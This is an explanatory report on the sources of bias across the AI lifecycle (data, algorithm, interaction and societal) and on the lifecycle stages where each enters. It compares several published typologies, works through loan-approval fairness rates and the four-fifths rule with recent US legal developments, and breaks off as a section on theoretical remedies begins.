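# Sources of bias across the AI lifecycle: data, algorithm, interaction and societal bias, and where each can be reduced

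## What bias in AI means and where it can enter a system

Bias in artificial intelligence (AI), which many researchers call algorithmic bias, is a pattern in which a computer system serves some groups worse than others without good reason. Abeba Birhane's entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines it broadly, as "prejudicial, discriminatory, unjust, inaccurate, or otherwise disparate performance or outcomes" that are tied to attributes such as race or gender. AI systems rank job applicants, approve loans, match faces, advise doctors and write text. Most use machine learning, in which developers fit a model to many past examples, a step called training, and then use it to make predictions about new cases.

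Bias in AI is older than the current technology. In 1988 Britain's Commission for Racial Equality found a medical school guilty of discrimination because its computer program for shortlisting interview candidates marked down women and applicants with non-European names. The problem drew wider attention in 2016, when ProPublica reported that software used across the United States to predict reoffending was biased against Black defendants. Two years later Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial face-analysis products and found that their performance varied with gender and skin tone.

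Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, object to the common explanation for such results, that "the data is biased", because it treats data as a finished object, separate from the people who decided what to record and whom to include. The explanation also leaves out every decision made after the data is collected.

### Three meanings of one word

In statistics, bias is systematic error. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, contrasts it with random error, which can distort any single result but evens out over many. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms heavy is biased, unlike one whose readings scatter around the right weight. A model that overestimates every house price by five per cent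 is also biased in this sense, even if it wrongs nobody.

Lawyers use "bias" differently, to mean unlawful discrimination. US courts generally recognise two forms, as Schwartz and colleagues explain. Disparate treatment is a decision that treats someone less favourably than others in a similar position because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact is a policy or practice that looks neutral but disproportionately harms a group with such a trait. The Supreme Court read disparate impact into employment law in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), where an employer had required a high-school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with job performance, and both excluded Black workers at a higher rate. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel summarised the three steps of a current disparate-impact employment case in *Constitutionality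 of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). First, the worker shows that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer then has to show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

Under disability law, by contrast, a claim often concerns one person whom a test screened out because of a disability. Schwartz and colleagues warn that a system can perform equally well on average for disabled and non-disabled people and still screen individuals out.

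Most people who call a system biased mean it in the moral sense. *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, defines a biased system in this sense as one that discriminates systematically and unfairly. On their account, discrimination is unfair when it denies somebody a good or assigns them a bad outcome on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. In their example of a credit adviser, a program that turns down people who consistently fail to pay their bills is systematic but not biased, because its grounds are reasonable. A random glitch that corrupts one applicant's record is unfair to that applicant, but it is not bias because it is not systematic. A program that regularly gives poor ratings to people with ethnic surnames is biased because it is both systematic and unfair.

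A decision can be biased in one of the three senses but not in another. A manager who rejects one applicant because of her race has broken the law, though there may be no pattern. A model can also be free of statistical error and still be unfair. Suppose banks refused for decades to lend in one district, businesses there closed, and residents now fall behind on loans more often. A model that predicts this correctly makes no systematic mistake. Whether it is reasonable to put today's residents at a disadvantage because of that history is a moral question that better measurement will not settle. Most disputes about bias are therefore about the second of Friedman and Nissenbaum's conditions, because people have to argue about which grounds are appropriate, whereas an auditor can count how often a pattern recurs.

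Some scholars would rather drop the word "bias". According to Birhane, they complain that "algorithmic bias" is so abstract that it makes racism or misogyny sound like a technical side effect for which nobody is responsible.

### One loan system, stage by stage

Suresh and Guttag follow an imaginary loan-approval system from data collection to deployment. Schwartz and colleagues start earlier, when someone decides that there is a problem and that AI should solve it. Adding monitoring at the end makes seven stages, and at each one someone at the bank makes a decision that can favour one group over another.

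When it chooses the problem, the bank decides what to predict. Predicting whether an applicant will repay may sound like predicting how much profit a customer will bring, but a customer who pays late fees for years may look bad on repayment and good on profit. The bank could also decide that it does not need a model.

Data collection begins with choosing a population, such as everyone in the state, everyone who has applied for a loan before, or everyone with a credit card. The team then picks features, the facts that the model will take as inputs, such as income, debts and occupation. It also picks a label, the recorded answer that the model will learn to predict, which here is whether a past borrower repaid. The bank wants to know creditworthiness, but nobody can observe that, so it uses the repayment record as a proxy, a measurable quantity that takes its place. This label exists only for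 people whose loans the bank approved.

In data preparation, the team cleans the records. Some credit histories have gaps, and the team can estimate the missing values or remove those people from the data. If recent immigrants have most of the gaps, either choice mainly affects them. The team also splits the records, and in Suresh and Guttag's illustration, 600 of 1,000 go to training, 100 to comparing versions of the model, and 300 to a final test.

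During model development, developers choose a type of model and an objective, which is the quantity that training is designed to minimize. A common objective is the average error over all training records. If one group makes up five per cent of those records, its errors have little effect on the average, so a model can do badly on that group while scoring well overall.

The team then evaluates the model and chooses which numbers to report. Suresh and Guttag point out that applicants worry about being refused a loan they deserve, while the lender may care more about loans that aren't repaid. A single accuracy figure does not separate these two kinds of error. The 300 test records would also contain only about fifteen people from a group that makes up five per cent of the data, too few to show whether the model works for them.

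The model outputs a score between 0 and 1, so before deployment somebody has to set the cut-off between approval and refusal. Somebody also designs the screen that loan officers see and decides whether a refused applicant can appeal. Applicants may not resemble the people in the records, for instance if the bank has just opened branches in another state.

During monitoring, the bank decides what to track and when to retrain the model. It finds out whether the people it approved repaid, but never whether the people it refused would have repaid. If it trains the next model only on the borrowers it approved, the old refusals shape the new model. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs influence the data or the people it later learns from.

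A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, goes through these stages differently. In pretraining, developers train it to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents, so their choice and filtering of documents takes the place of the bank's sampling. Filtering can itself do harm. Birhane cites work by Dodge and colleagues (2021) on blocklists, lists of words that developers use to throw out objectionable pages, which removed a disproportionate amount of text from and about minority groups, including language that LGBTQI+ communities use to discuss sexual health. Developers then train the model further on human preferences, adjusting it towards the answers that people liked when they compared several, so the result depends on whom the developers hired and what instructions they gave. Next, a company designs the product by writing the model's standing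 instructions, setting its defaults and deciding what it should refuse. The choice of problem can come last, as when a bank sets a general-purpose model to work on loan files long after another company collected the data.

### Four categories of source

Authors divide the sources of bias in different ways, but four categories cover most of the ground.

Data bias is unfairness that comes from what data people collected, whom they sampled, how they measured and labelled the data, and how old it is. For example, if a company trains a voice-controlled telephone menu on recordings of its office staff, hardly any of whom are over sixty, the menu may mishear older callers.

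Algorithm bias is unfairness added or increased by design choices such as the objective, the type of model, compression or further training. For example, the same company might shrink its voice model to run on cheap phones. Errors could then rise slightly for most callers but sharply for those with an uncommon accent, even though the recordings are the same.

Interaction bias arises from how people use a system, such as when they misread it, trust it too much or feed their behaviour back into it. For example, a benefits office might give its caseworkers a fraud score for each claim. The caseworkers might examine a high score closely when they can easily talk to the claimant, but accept it unchecked when the claimant speaks another language. This tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking is called automation bias, and here it disadvantages claimants who don't share the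 caseworkers' language.

Societal bias consists of unfair patterns in institutions and society that exist before anyone builds a system and persist when nobody takes responsibility for the system's effects. For example, in a region where only the wealthy towns can attract physics teachers, a university's admissions model might correctly predict that students from the other towns will get lower marks in engineering, and admit few of them. Nobody takes responsibility for this if the admissions office attributes the decisions to the model and its vendor holds the university responsible.

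These categories overlap, as Suresh and Guttag say of their own. In the district where banks would not lend, the old refusals are a societal bias. They leave residents with thin credit files, which is a gap in the data. An objective that averages over all applicants puts little weight on getting thin files right. If loan officers then overrule the model mostly for applicants they know socially, who live elsewhere, their behaviour adds a fourth cause, and nobody could say exactly how much each cause contributed to a single refusal.

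Distinguishing the causes of bias matters because biases that look alike can need different fixes. Suresh and Guttag imagine a medical researcher whose model misses heart attacks in women. She adds more records of women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. A colleague's hiring model rates women as unsuitable more often than men. He also adds more women's records, but nothing changes because his labels are ratings that people gave to past candidates, and the new records contain the same prejudice.

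### Counting unequal treatment

Most studies of bias compare a few rates between groups. The table below illustrates these rates with invented counts for a bank whose model flags applicants it predicts will default (fail to repay). The bank refuses every flagged applicant. The table also shows whether the refused applicants would have defaulted, which a real bank cannot know.

| | Group A | Group B |
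|---|---|---|
| Would default, flagged and refused | 15 | 30 |
| Would default, approved | 5 | 10 |
| Would repay, flagged and refused | 10 | 20 |
| Would repay, approved | 70 | 40 |
| All applicants | 100 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome is true. Here that outcome is default, and the base rate is 20% in group A and 40% in group B. The selection rate is the share of a group that is chosen, which here means approved, and it is 75% in A and 50% in B. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. For B, this is 50/75, or about 0.67.

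Two further rates describe mistakes. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives, here the people who would repay, whom the model wrongly flags. In A, the bank refuses 10 of the 80 people who would repay, or 12.5%; in B, it refuses 20 of 60, or 33%. The false negative rate is the share of actual positives, here the people who would default, whom the model misses. It is 25% in both groups (5 of 20 in A and 10 of 40 in B). A final measure is the share of flagged people who are true positives, meaning they would default. It is 60% in both groups (15 of 25 in A and 30 of 50 in B).

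The bank can argue that the model is fair because a flag means the same thing whichever group an applicant belongs to. A reliable borrower in group B can argue that it is unfair because she is more than two and a half times as likely to be wrongly refused as a reliable borrower in group A. Both calculations are correct, and this kind of conflict is usually unavoidable when base rates differ between groups.

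Authors differ on which outcome they call "positive" and which "negative", and neither word implies approval or disapproval. Suresh and Guttag call getting the loan the positive outcome, so a deserving applicant whom the bank turns away is a false negative in their example but a false positive in the table above.

### The four-fifths rule and its uncertain standing

In hiring and promotion, US agencies generally take a selection rate below four-fifths (0.8) of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). If the table described job applicants, group B's impact ratio of 0.67 would be below this threshold.

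The four-fifths rule is crude. With four applicants in each group, three successes against two would give the same ratio of 0.67, and chance could easily explain the difference. Courts therefore also consider statistical significance, or whether a gap is too large to be plausibly due to chance. But in large samples, even small gaps can be significant. With 100,000 applicants in each group, selection rates of 50% and 48% differ significantly, yet the impact ratio is 0.96, well above the 0.8 threshold. Schwartz and colleagues note that federal appeals courts disagree on whether a plaintiff must show that a gap is large enough to matter in practice as well as statistically significant. The ratio also depends on whether one counts approvals or refusals. Approval rates of 98% and 90% pass the four-fifths test, although the second group's refusal rate is five times the first's.

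The rule belongs to the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal bodies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted in 1978. The EEOC enforces employment discrimination law, and in May 2023 it issued *Title VII and AI*, a document on how the existing requirements may apply to AI selection tools. The government changed its position on June 9, 2026, when the Office of Legal Counsel told the EEOC that the guidelines are unconstitutional. The office argued that they allow liability for unequal effects without regard to likely intent and so push employers to decide by race. Its main example was the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, where white firefighters did better on a promotion exam. The department could keep the results and risk a lawsuit over their unequal effects, or discard them because of the candidates' race and risk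 a lawsuit for intentional discrimination.

In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, takes the other side. She argues that it is sensible to judge any screening device, as the law does, by whether it measures what the job requires, and that AI tools can reject qualified people for reasons even the employer can't explain. Her argument is especially strong for machine learning, because a model can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it. The Office of Legal Counsel's worry also applies to machine learning, because a developer who adjusts scores by race until the impact ratio reaches 0.8 is making decisions by race.

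The opinion does not amend the statute or end private and state-law claims, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the EEOC had sent a proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review. In its agenda, the EEOC projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027. The EEOC said other agencies could keep applying the guidelines in their own way, according to the National Law Review's coverage of the agenda.

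Lending, the subject of the table, is covered by its own statute, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule, effective July 21, under which the act does not recognise disparate impact. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) describes this as the first time in nearly fifty years that the agency responsible for the regulation has taken that view. It is unclear whether the courts will agree, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). Selection rates and impact ratios remain useful to researchers whatever the courts decide.

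### Withheld opportunities and demeaning portrayals

All of these rates measure who receives something and who does not. Suresh and Guttag, who take the distinction from Solon Barocas and colleagues, call the loss of a loan or a job an allocative harm. They distinguish it from representational harm, which occurs when a system stigmatises or stereotypes a group, as Google's photo app did when it labelled Black people as gorillas. Approval rates would not reveal that harm, because nobody was denied a loan. Suresh and Guttag observe that allocative harm gets more attention, partly because people can measure it.

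One kind can lead to the other. Many language systems have relied on word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words and place those with similar uses close together. Garg and colleagues (2018) found that embeddings trained on text from a given decade reflect that decade's prejudices about women and ethnic minorities. In such embeddings, "engineer" tends to be closer to words for men and "nurse" to words for women. That association produces stereotyped text in a translation program, and it could keep a woman from getting an interview if a program uses it to match CVs to vacancies.

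## How the main typologies divide the sources of bias

Researchers and standards bodies have drawn up many lists of the sources of bias. The lists agree less than their shared vocabulary suggests, largely because they are based on different questions. Friedman and Nissenbaum classify bias by where it originated, Suresh and Guttag by the stage at which it enters, and others by the direction it moves between data, algorithms and people. Two experts who agree on every fact about a system can therefore classify its bias differently.

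### Sorting by origin

Friedman and Nissenbaum developed three categories of bias by studying 17 computer systems in fields such as banking, medicine and law, at a time when programmers still wrote most decision rules by hand. Preexisting bias comes from institutions, practices and attitudes that exist before the system does. Its source can be society at large, one organisation, or a single client or designer with influence over the product. Technical bias comes from how designers solve technical problems, such as fitting results onto a screen or turning a human quality into a number. Emergent bias appears only when real users work with the system, usually some time after it is finished, because the users, their values or the state of knowledge have changed.

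*Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems*, a workshop report by Friedman, Brok and colleagues (1996), gives an example of technical bias from American elections. Punch-card voting machines came with long written instructions, and voters with little schooling were more likely to misunderstand them and spoil their ballots. The report's example of emergent bias is educational software that rewards competition between players. The software may have suited the pupils its designers had in mind, but it disadvantages pupils from cultures that prize cooperation.

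Friedman and Nissenbaum's best-known case is airline reservation systems. In the 1980s, American Airlines' Sabre and United's Apollo dominated the American market. A travel agent entered a customer's request, and the system ranked the possible flights and showed a few per screen. The ranking favoured journeys on which one airline flew every leg. For example, a traveller going from Phoenix to London might fly American to New York and change planes there. The change was equally inconvenient whether she continued with American or British Airways, but American's flight ranked higher. The rule disadvantaged foreign airlines, which had few routes inside the United States, and domestic airlines that did not fly abroad. The display increased this disadvantage because agents made about 90% of their bookings from the first screen.

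This case is hard to classify. If the two airlines wrote the rule to sell their own seats, the bias is preexisting, because they deliberately built a commercial interest into the software. If engineers used "same airline throughout" as a stand-in for convenience, the bias is technical. The code would look identical either way, so an outsider would need the companies' memos to tell the difference. Sorting by origin draws attention to history and motive, but it requires evidence that people outside the company seldom have.

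### Sorting by stage

Suresh and Guttag organise their list so that a developer can go through a project step by step and ask what might go wrong. Suresh and Guttag have seven categories:

- Historical bias arises when the world as it is or was leads a model to harmful results, even though the data records that world perfectly.
- Representation bias arises when the development data contains too little of some part of the population, so that the model works badly there. Perfect sampling does not prevent it. If pregnant people make up 5% of adults aged 18 to 40, they will make up about 5% of a faithful sample, and the model will have little to learn from.
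- Measurement bias arises when features or labels are poor proxies, or when their quality varies between groups. A company might count mistakes to judge its factory workers but watch one site more closely than the others, and so find more mistakes there.
- Aggregation bias arises when developers build one model for groups in which the same input means different things. General-purpose language tools misread posts by gang-involved young people in Chicago, for instance, because some phrases that looked aggressive were lyrics by a local rapper.
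- Learning bias arises when modelling choices widen the gaps in performance between groups. Developers who shrink a model to save memory can cause it, because a small model tends to keep what it learned about common cases and lose the rest.
- Evaluation bias arises when a benchmark, a shared dataset on which developers compare their models, does not resemble the people the system will serve. Reporting only an overall score makes it worse.
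- Deployment bias arises when people use a model for something other than the problem its developers meant it to solve. Courts have used scores that predict reoffending to help decide how long a sentence should be.

*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) listed only six categories. Suresh and Guttag later added a seventh, learning bias, for which they credit work by Sara Hooker. A developer who used the earlier list to search for causes would have checked the data, the benchmarks and the users, but might never have questioned the training objective.

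Sabre and Apollo fit this scheme badly. Nobody trained them on examples, so there was no sample that could be unrepresentative, and there was no benchmark either. Measurement bias is the closest match, if "same airline throughout" was a poor proxy for convenience.

### Sorting by direction

Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning*, describe a loop in which data shapes algorithms, algorithms shape what users do, and users produce new data. They assign nineteen types of bias to the three steps of this loop. Seven, including measurement and representation bias, pass from data to algorithms. Five pass from algorithms to users. The other seven pass from users to data, including self-selection bias, which affects an opinion poll when the most enthusiastic supporters are the most likely to answer.

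Mehrabi and colleagues illustrate the whole loop with a search engine. People click mostly on the top results, whatever their quality. If the company treats those clicks as a sign of relevance, the same pages stay at the top and collect still more clicks. The airline reservation systems fit this scheme better than one that divides bias by stage. Mehrabi and colleagues would call the advantage of appearing on the first screen a ranking or presentation bias, which runs from algorithm to user. If the airlines had then ranked flights by past bookings, users' choices would have fed back into the ranking and completed the loop.

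Mehrabi and colleagues placed each type of bias on the arrow where they thought it had the most effect, but they stress that the types are intertwined. *A survey on bias in machine learning research* (2023) adds arrows from data to user and from user to user, where the users include the scientists themselves. For example, data-to-user bias occurs when a dataset misleads an analyst, and user-to-user bias occurs when a researcher passes on slanted findings.

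### The standards bodies

In their 2022 publication for the US standards institute, Schwartz and colleagues divide bias into three categories. Systemic bias results from institutional procedures that favour some groups over others. It can occur without prejudice, when a majority follows existing rules. Their examples include everyday infrastructure that people with disabilities cannot use. Statistical and computational bias comes from unrepresentative samples, wrong data and models too simple for what they describe. Human bias comes from the mental shortcuts of individuals and groups, and can affect a project from its commissioning to its use. The publication lists about fifty named biases under these categories.

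They pair the categories with a lifecycle of four stages: pre-design, design and development, deployment, and test and evaluation. Pre-design includes both framing the problem and identifying the data, so it covers two of the seven stages in the loan example. The grouping fits their argument that it matters who holds power when a project begins. If a few managers with similar backgrounds decide what to predict and which records to use, later checks will be based on those decisions.

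ISO/IEC TR 24027 (2021), a technical report from two international standards organisations, also has three headings: human cognitive bias, data bias, and bias introduced by engineering decisions. It puts societal bias under human cognitive bias, alongside automation bias. Schwartz and colleagues give institutions their own category, which seems better. A hospital might respond to cognitive bias by training its staff, but if it is in a wealthy suburb, it would still see mostly wealthy patients.

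### The five schemes side by side

The table classifies every category in these schemes as data, algorithm, interaction or societal bias and shows the stage at which the bias usually enters. If a category spans more than one kind, the main one is listed first.

| Scheme | Category | Kind of bias | Stage where it enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman and Nissenbaum | Preexisting | Societal | Problem choice onwards |
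| | Technical | Algorithm | Model development, deployment |
| | Emergent | Interaction | Deployment, monitoring |
| Suresh and Guttag | Historical | Societal | Data collection |
| | Representation | Data | Data collection |
| | Measurement | Data | Data collection, data preparation |
| | Aggregation | Algorithm | Model development |
| | Learning | Algorithm | Model development |
| | Evaluation | Data, algorithm | Evaluation |
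| | Deployment | Interaction | Deployment |
| Mehrabi and colleagues | Data to algorithm | Data | Data collection, data preparation |
| | Algorithm to user | Interaction, algorithm | Model development to deployment |
| | User to data | Data, societal, interaction | Data collection, monitoring |
| Schwartz and colleagues | Systemic | Societal | Problem choice onwards |
| | Statistical and computational | Data, algorithm | Data collection to evaluation |
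| | Human | Interaction, data | Every stage |
| ISO/IEC TR 24027 | Human cognitive | Interaction, societal | Every stage |
| | Data | Data | Data collection, data preparation |
| | Engineering decisions | Algorithm | Model development |

Thirteen of the nineteen categories fit a single kind. Most of the other six are broad headings such as "human", which covers both the annotator who labels a record and the judge who later reads a score. The exception is evaluation bias, which is narrow but includes both an unrepresentative test set and a badly chosen measure of success.

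### Problems that change boxes

The same problem can land in different places, and a reader who meets it under one name may look for the wrong remedy.

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, illustrate historical bias with a tool that Amazon built between 2014 and 2017 to rate applicants for technical jobs. Amazon trained it on ten years of its own hiring, and the tool marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Deleting the gendered words did not fix this, because the model used other proxies for gender, and Amazon abandoned the project. Darapaneni and colleagues attribute the bias to the world that the data accurately recorded.

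That is true if one reads the data as a record of whom Amazon hired, but Amazon presumably wanted to know who would be good at the job. If its past managers had underrated women, the hiring record was a poor proxy for ability, and this is measurement bias, as in Suresh and Guttag's hiring model with prejudiced ratings. If the managers had judged fairly and few women had applied, the record was a sound proxy and the bias is historical. To tell which kind of bias it had, Amazon would have needed to know how the women it turned down would have performed.

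The schemes also classify historical bias differently. Schwartz and colleagues list it as systemic, while Mehrabi and colleagues list it as user-to-data bias, alongside self-selection. Mehrabi and colleagues share with Suresh and Guttag the example of an image search for "CEO". Women led 5% of Fortune 500 companies in 2018, so results showing 5% women would have been accurate about those companies, but Google changed its results to show more. Classifying this as user-to-data bias makes it look like a flaw in what people put online, although a perfect archive of the web would have produced the same pictures. Calling it societal makes it clearer that Google had to decide what its results should show.

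The typologies place annotators' prejudice in at least three different categories. Suresh and Guttag count it as measurement bias, because annotators produce the labels. Schwartz and colleagues list annotator reporting under human bias, and Darapaneni and colleagues have a separate category for labelling. In the four-way scheme it is data bias, because it enters through the data, even if the annotator learned the prejudice from the surrounding society.

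However, labels can be bad even when annotators are not prejudiced. Arias-Duart, Cardello and Cortés (2025), in *Bias by Design?*, looked for bias in the data of a Spanish research programme on diseases of old age. A study of hearing loss had recorded participants' occupations using standard categories that did not include homemakers. After the team added the category, 35% of the women fell into it and none of the men. Even an unprejudiced annotator would have had no suitable category for these women in the original list. Annotators can also disagree without being prejudiced. Maghool and Ceravolo (2026), in *The Gold in Bias*, imagine three people labelling a review which says that a product came late but that customer service was very helpful. One calls it negative, another positive and the third neutral, depending on how much they care about punctuality.

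Data can be outdated when a model is trained or become outdated while the model is in use. Suppose two banks use models trained on records from twenty years ago, but one trained its model today and the other trained its model when the records were new. The first bank's data was outdated from the start, which Suresh and Guttag call representation bias, as when data from Boston thirty years ago does not represent Boston today. The second bank's data was sound when it built the model, so its problem is what Friedman and Nissenbaum call emergent bias. The remedy is to monitor the model and retire it when it no longer fits, rather than to collect better data. Mehrabi and colleagues call the two problems temporal bias and emergent bias, and place them on different arrows of their feedback loop. Old text can also preserve old prejudices, as word embeddings from earlier decades do, which is historical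 bias.

Mehrabi and colleagues organise their whole scheme around the feedback loop, so they have no separate category for it. Suresh and Guttag have none either. They describe the entire process as cyclic and mention one loop under measurement bias, in which a closely watched factory site shows more mistakes and is then watched even more closely. Schwartz and colleagues list feedback loops among the statistical biases. Darapaneni and colleagues cite a result by Ensign and colleagues as evidence that a loop can create bias as well as enlarge bias from elsewhere. A model that directs police patrols can become biased from an unbiased start, because its own predictions generate the arrests on which developers train it next. That is a reason to treat the loop as a source in its own right, which this report classes as a form of interaction bias.

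The typologies classify unsuitable benchmarks differently. Mehrabi and colleagues place evaluation bias between algorithm and user, although an unsuitable benchmark causes harm before any user sees the product. Schwartz and colleagues treat it as a sampling problem, which better fits the standard example of face-analysis benchmarks. Suresh and Guttag report that dark-skinned women appear in 7.4% of the images in one such benchmark, Adience, and 4.4% of those in another, IJB-A. A product that failed on a third of the dark-skinned women in IJB-A would lose only about 1.5 percentage points of overall accuracy. Although a poor benchmark does not make any single model worse at recognising faces, it misleads everyone who uses it to choose between models, so its effect can spread further than that of one company's training data.

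### Is weak accountability a source of bias?

None of the five schemes has a main category for weak accountability, meaning that nobody has to explain or answer for what a system does. Yet writers on bias often discuss it, along with the loss of public trust. Whether either counts as a source of bias depends on how "source" is defined.

Weak accountability is arguably a source of bias. Suppose a benefits office uses a model that wrongly rejects 10% of valid claims in each of two groups. People in one group know how to appeal and get half of these decisions reversed, while people in the other have no practical way to appeal. The share of valid claims that stay rejected is then 5% in the first group and 10% in the second. The model treated both groups alike, so the whole gap comes from their unequal ability to appeal. This matches what Schwartz and colleagues mean by systemic bias, in which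 a procedure favours one group even if nobody involved is prejudiced.

More often, weak accountability explains why a bias lasted, not how it began. If the same office heard no appeals, both groups would stay at 10%, which is bad service but not a disparity. If the model had wrongly rejected 10% of one group and 20% of the other, the lack of appeals would have preserved the gap without creating it. Friedman and colleagues seem to have had this kind of case in mind. They wanted the profession to set a reasonable standard of freedom from bias "against which negligence can be judged", and they advised designers to log biases as they log software bugs. Both proposals give someone a reason to find and fix a bias, wherever it came from. *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI* (2026), which covers AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, likewise lists failures to reduce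 bias and failures to assign responsibility as separate recurring risks.

Weak accountability can also result from using AI, since the university with the admissions model had to defend its own decisions until it could blame the model. Lost trust is more clearly a consequence. Schwartz and colleagues warn that people who feel a system judged them unfairly when they applied for a job or a loan may come to trust AI less. Lost trust could then cause representation bias, because if members of one group stopped applying to a bank or refused to join medical studies, the next dataset would contain fewer of them.

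Accountability that differs between groups produces a disparity by itself, as in the office where only some people can appeal, so it belongs with societal bias. If accountability is equally weak for everyone, it is better described as a condition that lets other biases persist, because fixing only the appeals process would leave the original fault in the model. Lost trust is a source of bias only once it has changed who appears in the data or who uses the system.

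### How far recent reviews agree

Arias-Duart and colleagues compared the stages in nine papers' schemes. All nine cover the data, building the model and introducing it into use. Five add an earlier stage for formulating the problem, and only two include monitoring afterwards. The authors describe this as broad agreement, which is right at this level of detail, but some of the agreement is superficial. One paper names its stages pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing, terms that usually describe where a developer applies a remedy. A developer can adjust a model's outputs in post-processing to offset a bias that may have entered years earlier with the data.

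Authors disagree once they name particular biases. Arias-Duart and colleagues found that some labels include others and that some fit several categories. They treat institutional bias, for example, as a mixture of historical and aggregation bias. The categories are hard to separate even in their own classification, which puts sex differences in their data under historical bias. Their main example, a shortage of women aged 80 to 89 in a study of Parkinson's disease, looks at least as much like representation bias.

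Some terms also mean different things to different authors. Suresh and Guttag use "aggregation bias" for a fault in a model that treats different groups alike. Mehrabi and colleagues use it for drawing false conclusions about individuals from a whole population, a mistake an analyst can make without building a model. They include Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses within its parts. Their example is graduate admissions at Berkeley. The university admitted a smaller share of women than of men overall because women tended to apply to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. Within departments, women did as well as men or slightly better.

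The term "user bias" is even more ambiguous. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) uses it largely for the decisions and assumptions of the people who create the software, whom Mehrabi and colleagues would not call users. The same review found 34 papers that discuss data bias and only 13 that discuss user bias. It suggests that researchers may consider user bias less important or find it harder to measure. These counts reflect what researchers have studied and provide little evidence of how much unfairness comes from each source.

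### Additions for generative models

Most of these schemes describe systems that sort or score people. Reviews from 2026 extend them to generative models, which produce text, images or other content. Maghool and Ceravolo collect 30 types of bias from both kinds of system and add stages for pretraining, for fine-tuning and prompt design, and for generating the answer. They trace the types to societal prejudice, human subjectivity and technical limitations. In one of their examples, a user asks a news site's chatbot why environmental regulations are harmful to the economy, and the chatbot explains the harm without questioning the premise. In the four-way scheme this starts as interaction bias, because the slant comes from the question. If annotators had rewarded agreeable answers during fine-tuning, their judgements would be a second cause.

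*Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives a shorter list of places where bias enters a generative system. It names the training data, the goals developers set, the architecture, and the way the model splits text into pieces, which can suit some languages better than others. It also names standing instructions, annotators' choices during fine-tuning, and the tests developers use to judge the result. Its warning about tests goes further than Suresh and Guttag's. Designers build their own assumptions into a test, and those assumptions become the model's target once developers aim for a high score.

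Darapaneni and colleagues add two sources of bias that older lists lack. Retrieval bias affects systems that look up documents before answering. Someone who asks about a government benefit in Santali, an Indian language with little digital text, may get an answer drawn from an English circular, or no answer. Memory bias affects agents that store notes about the people they interact with. If an agent once inferred that a customer was "likely low income", it may act on that guess in every later conversation, and the customer cannot ask for a correction because no official record contains it.

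Their list is also a small example of how typologies change when people reuse them. They present it as Suresh and Guttag's seven sources plus these two. It has ten entries, not the nine given in its heading, because it leaves out evaluation bias and adds labelling and feedback.

Most of the additions fit easily into the four kinds of bias. Standing instructions are design choices, so they fall under algorithm bias, and a thin collection of documents is a data bias. But data bias can now enter at different times. In the loan example, it enters before training. A system that looks things up can acquire it any time after launch, when somebody adds or deletes documents, and an agent can acquire it in the middle of a conversation. Agents also pass information through several steps, and *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI* describes how a biased signal can spread from an agent's perception to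 its reasoning and planning. An auditor who inspects only the last step might then blame the planning for a fault in the input.

### From a category to a cause

A typology is most useful at the start of an investigation, for deciding which biases to suspect. As a rule of thumb, Suresh and Guttag would look first for representation and evaluation bias in image recognition, because developers often gather pictures from the web, where some groups and places are scarce. They suspect measurement bias when the labels are human decisions, such as diagnoses or ratings. They suspect aggregation bias in medicine, where the same disease can present differently in women and men, and deployment bias wherever a person acts on the model's advice. They deliberately give no checklist of remedies, because one would imply that general solutions exist. Maghool and Ceravolo also warn that people can know a bias's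 origin without knowing how to intervene, so for each type they record the stage, the technical flaw and the kind of evidence that could reveal it.

Assigning a case of bias to a category does not prove what caused it. Buolamwini and Gebru measured the errors of commercial face-analysis products from the outside. In 2019, Suresh and Guttag wrote that representation bias in the training data was "likely" the cause of the poor results for dark-skinned women. Darapaneni and colleagues, who use the case as their standard example of representation bias, stated without qualification in 2026 that the products failed because of how companies had built their training sets. That explanation is plausible, but the error rates alone cannot rule out others, such as a training objective that gave rare faces too little weight.

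A comparison that changes only the suspected cause can show whether it contributes to the bias. For example, if the company whose telephone menu mishears older callers suspects representation bias, it can add recordings of older people, retrain the model in the same way and count the errors again on the same test calls. If the errors fall, the shortage of recordings was at least part of the cause. Otherwise, the company might check whether its transcribers also misheard the older speakers, or compare the full-sized model with the smaller version it made for cheap phones.

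## What theory shows about matching a remedy to a source

A company that retrains its voice model starts from errors and looks for their cause, whereas theorists specify a source of bias, assume that everything else is sound, and calculate what each remedy would do. Theorists know the truth exactly within such a model, which nobody does for a real bank or court. But their conclusions hold only where the assumptions do, and some of the assumptions are strong.

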